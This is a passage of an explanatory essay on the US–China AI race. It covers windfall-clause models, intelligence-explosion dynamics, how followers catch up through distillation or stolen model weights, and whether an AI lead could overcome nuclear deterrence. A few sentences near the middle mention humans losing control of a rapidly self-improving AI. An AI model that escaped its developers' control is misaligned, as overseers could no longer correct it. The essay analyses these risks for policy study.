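Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine one way of reducing that temptation. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner keeps less, and the losers get some of what they care about from the donations. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with a pledged share t and a number g for how bad the donations are compared with ruin, on the same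 scale as enmity. The rivals then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t) / (1 − tg).

Take the worst case from before, with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, and suppose that g is 0.4, so that money given away is worth 60 per cent as much to each company as money it keeps:

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
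| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 94% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Pledging half the prize hardly helps, because the leader is only slightly ahead and the other half is still worth competing for. Pledging 94 per cent removes the danger completely and leaves the leader six times better off than it would be without the clause. It would otherwise expect a nine in ten chance of ruin, so it gains by giving up most of the prize to avoid that. In this example the leader gains from such a clause as long as g is below 0.91, so it would benefit even from donations it considers almost worthless. Bova and colleagues find more generally that companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

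Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a company that stayed out would deny the benefit to itself as well as its rivals. They also find that companies that sign before they know their positions in the race would rarely want to leave after learning them. This shows that the promise could survive the race, but the winner might still break it afterwards. They acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

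Sharing the prize is harder still between states, because governments fear that the winner could dominate them. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided like money, but a winner can't give away 94 per cent of its military superiority.

### What assumed payoffs can show

None of these researchers measured the payoffs. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to obtain. So the 90 per cent chance of disaster in the first table is not a forecast. A lead of 0.1 is one the follower could erase by giving up ten percentage points of safety, and nobody knows how many months of progress or points on a capability index that represents.

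All the models also rest on the assumption that safety work slows developers down. This is sometimes true, but if customers wanted reliable systems, or if safety research also produced better AI, careful developers would fall behind less than they do in the models.

Some results follow directly from an assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. They then find that races involving autocracies are more dangerous. They also find, less obviously, that a democracy facing an autocracy would cut its own precautions in response. But because they assumed the difference in attitudes, their results aren't evidence that autocracies really are more willing to risk a disaster with AI.

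The models are more useful for working out what someone must believe to hold a particular view. For example, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead holds in the model of Armstrong and colleagues when enmity is exactly 1, where the leader's safety equals its lead. At an enmity of 0.4, the leader could take precautions that set it back by two and a half times its lead before the follower had any reason to undercut it. This enmity is the follower's, so if the United States is ahead, Amodei's rule assumes that the Chinese government would consider an American victory as bad as ruin for everyone, including China.

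## Would the first to build transformative AI stay ahead?

How much a rival has to fear from losing depends on how far ahead the winner would be and for how long. Here, the *lag* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and the *gap* is how much better the leader's system is today. The lag can stay at six months while the gap grows from trivial to enormous, or shrinks to nothing.

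### Stealth bombers and nuclear weapons

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* separates technologies that a country either has or lacks, such as nuclear weapons, from those that come in degrees, such as stealth bombers. When the United States invented nuclear weapons, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, but when it invented stealth bombers, they still had planes that were only slightly worse. Electricity and cars also come in degrees. Toyota started making cars long after Ford, and Alexander considers it just as important today.

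Alexander thinks AI comes in degrees too, so a country two years behind would still have AI, but it would be somewhat worse. The exception is a fast takeoff, the sudden self-improvement mentioned earlier, in which China might go overnight from being six months ahead of America to having fusion power and starships. He doubts this will happen with current methods, because a lack of computing power often limits progress. He also complains that some people call AI just another technology when somebody raises its dangers, but a race that America must win when somebody suggests a delay.

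Being first to a technology that a country either has or lacks, such as the atomic bomb, may not give a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, cites this precedent in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, so the United States may lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb, unless the advantage is immediately decisive. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, adds that getting the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War.

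So a threshold makes the gap very large, but the lag still determines how long the gap lasts. In AI, the lags are much shorter than four years.

### How a fixed lag can become a wide gap

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) describes and criticises Nick Bostrom's model of self-improvement, in which the speed of a system's improvement is its "optimisation power" divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If an AI supplies the effort itself, it supplies more as it becomes more intelligent, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence grows exponentially.

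*Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, may rise too. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly rather than explosively. A lead would then matter less over time. A developer with 20 points has twice the score of a rival with 10, but the same 10-point lead is only 1% once the rival has 1,000.

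Under exponential growth, a follower with a fixed lag always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. For that fraction to shrink, growth has to be faster than exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a toy model of such growth that Ray Solomonoff devised in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research make computers faster, which makes the AIs faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months.

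The table compares this with constant growth, in which every doubling takes two years. In both cases the developers start from a capability of 1, and the follower starts six months after the leader.

| Years since the leader started | Constant growth: leader, follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader, follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0, 1.7 | 1.2 | 2, 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.8, 2.4 | 1.2 | 4, 2.7 | 1.5 |
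| 3.5 | 3.4, 2.8 | 1.2 | 8, 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 3.7, 3.1 | 1.2 | 16, 5.3 | 3 |

The follower is six months behind the leader in every row. With accelerating growth, the leader ends up three times as capable as the follower, although the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months.

Solomonoff's model reaches infinity after four years, which isn't realistic. Ord points out that AI improves in steps and each step takes time. He calls the time from one system to its improved successor the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth may be extremely fast but can never become infinite.

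The generation time also affects how much a lag matters. A rival six months behind is one generation behind if each generation takes six months, but 26 generations behind if each takes a week. If each generation improves capability by 10 per cent, the leader would be 10 per cent ahead in the first case and about 12 times as capable in the second. Ord therefore warns that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely, and suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

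Some feedback loops already take only seconds, such as an AI redesigning the software around a model, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades.

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work, grows exponentially at a machine's pace for a while, and finally levels off. To see what this would do to a lead, let capability double every year at first, then every month for one year, and then stop. The follower goes through the same phases six months later:

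| Months since the leader's fast growth began | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

The leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for nearly a year, and then the two are equal. If the lag were three months, the leader would be at most about 8 times as capable. Even with a six-month lag, the ratio would stay below 10 if growth stopped after three fast doublings.

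The lead disappears in this example because both developers hit the same ceiling. Ord lists several things that might set the ceiling, including training data and the limits of neural networks and silicon chips. He leaves open whether every explosion would stop at the same level. A leader with better data or more chips might level off higher than its rival and stay ahead, or a follower with a better method might overtake it.

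### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by its models and its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

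That last figure is very likely too high, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since an engineer with an AI assistant may simply write longer programs.

Even accurate figures of this kind would not show whether progress can feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

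- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on an exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

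To estimate the actual figure, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that gap, it rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is too little. METR's survey figures would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The true value may be lower still, because research needs more than human labour.

But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would have been more than 17 per cent per point, enough to cross the threshold. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but they don't rule out that it soon will.

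The record of the best models is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. A strong acceleration ought to have bent that line upwards by now, though it might not do so straight away. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it speed up, and it can also be fast without being self-amplifying.

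If an acceleration comes, it may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of the research than at others. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other. The first developer to have such a spurt would gain a lead, but its rivals could close much of the gap when they had the same spurt later.

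The acceleration may also be narrow. Computers can check quickly whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so AI may improve quickly at coding, mathematics and algorithm design but slowly at messier work. A company might then be years ahead of its rivals in AI research but only slightly ahead in anything a factory or an army could use. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless warn that a broad acceleration could turn a small difference in technical skill into a large difference in power.

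### How followers catch up

The tables above assume that the follower has to discover everything for itself. In practice it can learn from the leader.

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that when organisations share their improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation would be on its own. In such a field, the leader's acceleration depends partly on its rivals' work. If every organisation kept its improvements secret to protect a lead, the acceleration that was supposed to widen that lead might stop.

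A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. This may require only ordinary paid access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI developers have already been accused of this. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then it can't sell access to that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that diminishing returns to data and computing power make catching up with the frontier easier than advancing it.

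A private model can still be stolen. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put the AI companies at level two or three, and the companies couldn't reach level four or five within a few months. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts therefore think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

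A thief gets only the model as it was when stolen, though, and needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it. In the example with phases, if a follower stole the leader's model in month 6 and took two months to put it to use, the leader's new model would by then be four times as capable as the stolen one. That is still far better than being 64 times behind. Theft during an explosion would therefore narrow a lead without necessarily ending it, and the leader could use its AI to improve its defences in the meantime.

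### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models give some idea of what an outsider can get without stealing anything. The best open models lag the best closed ones by four months on the Epoch index (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). An estimate from October 2025 was three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

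At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. Such discrepancies are hard to avoid, because companies release models in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can compare a trailing model with the leading model that scores just above it or just below it, or fit smooth lines to both groups. The choice makes a large difference for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. It was five months behind measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about two points more, and more than eight months behind measured from that of GPT-5, which scored about two points less.

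Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ even more. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, when every model at the top of its index was American. By the start of August 2026, the best Chinese model was 5.2 points behind the American leader, or about four and a half months at the recent pace. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 says the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026.

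The two findings differ on who has led, but their estimates of the gap are closer than they look. Stanford reports the gap as a difference in scores at one moment (2.7 per cent), while Epoch reports it as a lag in time (seven months). The best models scored about 160 on the Epoch index in mid-2026, so a 2.7 per cent gap there would be about 4 points, which the frontier takes nearly four months to gain. A small percentage gap can therefore mean a lag of several months. How much such a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

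These comparisons also depend on models that outsiders can test. If a company kept its best system for internal research, its lead would be longer than the public scores suggest. The scores also measure how well one copy of a model performs, not how many copies its owner can run.

### Chips, electricity and factories

Chips limit both the number of copies and how much those copies could speed up research, since automated researchers also have to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training runs took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. If that remains true, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. A shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion and keep the gap small.

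But it would slow a follower with fewer chips even more. If the follower progressed at 80 per cent of the leader's speed, it would fall another 2.4 months of progress behind every year. A leader can also use its revenue to buy more chips, which improve its AI and bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think that this loop is already operating within AI companies. Unlike the examples with a fixed lag, it could make the lag grow. For now, though, outside investment funds most of the companies' spending, so a laggard with a rich or patient backer can keep up for a long time.

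The United States has the advantage in money. Its private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion, and China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's report. The United States is weaker on electricity and public consent. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth over three years.

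Wang thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. He urges the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. If the main bottleneck is chips, the American lead may last, but if it is electricity and factories, China could overtake the United States without ever having the better model.

### Can a slower takeoff still give a decisive lead?

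A takeoff that lasted a few weeks would be over before a rival six months behind had begun its own. One that lasted several years would include both of them, and the gap would depend on how fast AI was improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable. The table uses the four months that Epoch AI found for open models and the seven that it found for Chinese ones:

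| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 7-month lag | Lag needed for a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 40 months |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 13 months |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 | 3.3 months |

A slow takeoff can therefore give a large lead, but only to a country that is years ahead. That country would have to protect its secrets for all that time, while its rivals looked for ways to stop it.

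Ten is an arbitrary figure, because nobody knows how large a decisive lead would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. They also cite Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, who reply to some of the sceptics of an intelligence explosion.

The size of a lead also depends on how one measures capability. Ord notes that progress can look exponential on one natural scale and linear on another. If the leader's AI fails at one step in 10,000 and the follower's at one step in 1,000, the leader's AI fails a tenth as often, but its success rate is only 0.09 percentage points higher. The difference hardly matters for a single step. In a task of 1,000 steps that all have to go right, the leader's AI would succeed 90 per cent of the time and the follower's 37 per cent. A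 modest lead could be decisive in some work, such as a long cyberattack, and almost irrelevant in other work.

Speed is also a problem for the leader. Alexander writes that everyone he knows who believes in a fast takeoff also expects it to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes people more likely to lose control of AI. If they did, the leader would lose its advantage. To become ten times as capable as a rival's AI that is four to seven months behind, the leader's AI would have to double in capability every five to nine weeks, and the leader would have to keep each new system under control.

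## What could the leader do to those behind it?

Suppose that one country gets far ahead in AI, keeps control of it, and decides to use it against a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could defeat their nuclear weapons too, and so could decide what happens to its rivals.

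The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so whether either could lose everything to the other depends largely on whether AI could overcome those weapons. A Lawfare article calls nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, the most important element of the race.

### What nuclear weapons protect

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND Corporation, 2025), he follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To do this, the country needs enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack, known as a second-strike capability.

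North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea can deter an invasion by itself because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't helped it to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

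Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. A country with much better AI might therefore win disputes over things its rival could live without, but it would struggle to make the rival surrender. The United States is 15 times as rich as Russia and still can't dictate what Russia does, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the two analysts' interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

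### Finding and destroying the weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let the leader escape this auction. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could creep up on a rival's nuclear forces and sabotage them.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how the leader might destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched. Radar satellites might spot the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites using pulses of light might detect a stationary one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The radar satellites could also track missile launchers on lorries. Missiles fired on low paths from submarines could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the rival little time to launch its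 own. Very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so make an attack less unthinkable.

Fearon replies that all of this would have to work together, the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers in the air and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Small failures matter a great deal here. Suppose the victim has 300 nuclear weapons, and each has the same independent chance of escaping the attack, getting past any missile defences and hitting its target:

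| Chance that each weapon gets through | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

If failures were independent, an attacker that stopped 99.9 per cent of the weapons would still have a one in four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. But they would not be independent, since one faulty sensor or one good decoy could save dozens of weapons. The attacker also couldn't measure the failure rate beforehand.

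The victim could also prepare by building decoys, or by moving missile submarines into a large lake such as Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy vessels can't follow. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the analyst Edward Geist argues that AI might make hiding easier by acting as a "fog of war machine" that deceives the attacker's sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among the weapons that might undermine deterrence, because an attacker could use it to disguise its intentions.

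### The price of a shield

If the leader could shoot down missiles reliably, it wouldn't have to destroy every weapon on the ground. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. That rate would still let three through, and three nuclear missiles could destroy three cities. He expects robot factories to improve on it by making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

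Whether a missile shield is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a missile with the cost of the missile itself. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, defending would be cheaper than attacking.

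That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, production and launches make up between 31 and 51 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on research and administration. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production and launch costs. Pimpale thinks much of that spending is also for engineering and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

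A much richer leader might be able to defeat its rival's deterrent even if that cost more than the rival spent maintaining it. If the leader's economy were ten times the size of its rival's, it could spend three dollars for every dollar its rival spent and still use a smaller share of its income. Fearon says economic growth gives a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, but this is true only while a deterrent costs far less to maintain than to defeat.

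His best argument that it will stay cheap is that nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. A country that feared a perfect missile shield could hide small bombs in its rival's cities beforehand or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do to disarm a nuclear power, and finding hidden bombs isn't one of them. The leader's AI would presumably help with the search, but the leader would have to be confident it had found every bomb. Hiding bombs would be a desperate measure, though, because an accident or theft could be catastrophic.

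### Cyberattack and new weapons

A leader might hack the rival's nuclear forces instead of bombing them. But Fearon argues that a country can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and protect its radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. If a cyberattack did cut commanders off from their weapons, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the commanders regained control.

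Conventional forces are more vulnerable than nuclear ones. A country that could disable its rival's communications while protecting its own might win a conventional war, at least if it moved quickly. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon compares these advantages to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A nuclear power facing such advantages could lose disputed territory or an ally, which would be a serious defeat, but it would keep its government and cities. Fearon guesses that AI would generally help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire.

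Aschenbrenner also imagines diseases that kill only certain ethnic groups, and drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader and their families with instant death. Fearon doubts that anyone could aim a disease so precisely, because human genes vary too much, but he doesn't rule it out. The victim of a new way of killing millions could still retaliate, as with nuclear weapons. A threat to the leaders is different, because they would have to order the retaliation. They might give way sooner in Fearon's auction, or they might arrange for the weapons to fire without them. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch decision.

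### Can anyone judge what a superintelligence could do?

Fearon concedes that deterrence would fail if AI could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers in charge of its weapons. He considers this fanciful and complains that the debate often resembles Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone answers every countermeasure by imagining another power for the superintelligence, no policy could be good enough.

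So he looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't break the laws of physics. It couldn't know which of two lines of attack a general had picked by a private coin toss until the order went out. It couldn't predict exactly how a war would unfold, because too much depends on details nobody can observe. And people with conflicting aims would still have to make thousands of decisions before a new weapon was ready to use.

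Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is an equally good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that there would be "no contest". The comparison with gorillas is also imperfect, because gorillas never had a way to destroy human cities. And if people still controlled the AI, somebody would have to decide to attack. Uncertainty about what a superintelligence could do would restrain its owner as well as frighten rivals. A president whose AI predicted that a disarming strike would work couldn't test the prediction first, and would lose several cities if it was wrong.

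### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until all the other economies were tiny beside its own. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which calls its own conclusions tentative, examines how this might happen. If AI and robots do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth then gets faster as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches after t years a size of

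Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. Suppose that the leader starts with 60 per cent of the world's output, nobody trades or copies anything, and k is such that the leader's economy takes 15 years to double at first:

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 24 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
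| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |

Like Solomonoff's model, the formula eventually reaches infinity (here in year 30), but it shows how a modest initial advantage could become enormous.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to start with more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter, and if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Its share might pass 50 per cent during the transition to AGI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

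Copying is a bigger obstacle. American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, it might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. For America to outgrow the world, its government would have to block many sales that American companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks this would take a huge, coordinated effort, most plausibly by a group of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. One reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying is a smaller obstacle than that, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace and an intelligence explosion might not. The reader thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

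Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated two competing economies thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, and in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without an intelligence explosion if the leader learned from using its AI more widely or reinvested its profits in more hardware. In those cases the follower could often delay or prevent the leader's dominance by responding while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that it does what its owners want. Both assumptions favour the leader.

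A single company would find this much harder. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company's stock would have to double every month to catch up in that time. Forethought expected doubling to take about a year at first, though it now considers a faster pace more plausible after an explosion in software. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

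### What would the leader do with a year?

These routes to domination take time. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI before it could disarm a nuclear rival. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what a country that reached AGI a year or two ahead of China would do before China caught up.

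The leader could use its advantage, for example by hacking China's AI projects or bombing its data centres. With only a year's lead, it would have to do this before it could disarm China, and so would risk nuclear war. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Gwern thinks this plan for keeping the monopoly was workable but was never going to be carried out.

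If the leader shared or licensed its AI instead, it might gain China's cooperation. But it would be giving away what it had raced to get, and once China had a copy, the leader couldn't take it back. Renting out access would keep the AI under the leader's control, but China would then have a strong reason to build its own.

The leader could also do nothing and enjoy perhaps 10 per cent growth for a year. By then it would have shown the world that AGI was possible, and its rivals would have hurried to catch up. Gwern suspects that governments would drift into some easier stopgap like this. He doesn't think the leader could solve the problem by asking its AGI for a plan, since the AGI might only recommend an option the government had already refused.

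Gwern's challenge leaves out that the leader could use the year to make the AI safer, as Aschenbrenner hopes to do by "cashing in" part of the lead. The leader could also strengthen its own defences. Both are sensible reasons to want a lead, but neither involves dominating anyone, and a country that planned to do only these things could tell its rival so.

### The atomic monopoly and the colonial empires

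The United States faced Gwern's question from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. It didn't conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb.

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. This is evidence that a country can have an overwhelming weapon to itself and still not dominate its main rival. However, the United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and the Soviet army was enormous. An AI leader might have many new weapons. The United States also partly chose not to press its advantage, and another government might choose differently. On the other hand, the Soviet Union had no bombs to deter an attack during those years, whereas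 China and the United States both have them now.

The colonial empires are a much worse precedent for the loser. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the economies of industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Some industrialising countries used their advantage brutally. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, took Hong Kong and forced China to open its ports. By 1914 Europeans ruled almost all of Africa.

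Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But the Spanish also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, so the defeat wasn't due to superior weapons alone.

The colonies' experience applies best to countries that couldn't seriously damage a hostile AI leader's homeland, which includes most of the world but not the nuclear powers. The colonial powers also had generations to exploit their lead. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan copied Western industry and defeated Russia in 1905. Ethiopia used imported rifles to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. A follower that gets even some of the leader's technology in time may keep its independence.

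Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that great superiority is enough to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. Yet Saddam Hussein's government fell within weeks of the 2003 invasion and never returned. So the leader may fail to get what it wants and still take everything from the loser's rulers. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have violently rejected contact despite having only Stone Age technology. But as he partly admits, outsiders have little to gain there and have not tried very hard.

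### Losing rank, independence or life

A country could lose its rank without anyone harming it. The United States overtook Britain as the leading power, and Britain remained free and became much richer. In the table of growing economies above, everyone but the leader falls from 40 per cent of world output to 6, but they would still be better off than before because their own output nearly triples.

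How much those behind the leader gained would depend on whether it kept its inventions to itself. A drug designed by American AI would cure people in China if China could buy or copy it. Trade would continue as long as the leader needed foreign factories and materials. Forethought thinks the factory owners might get most of the gains from this trade if several AI companies competed for their business, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself.

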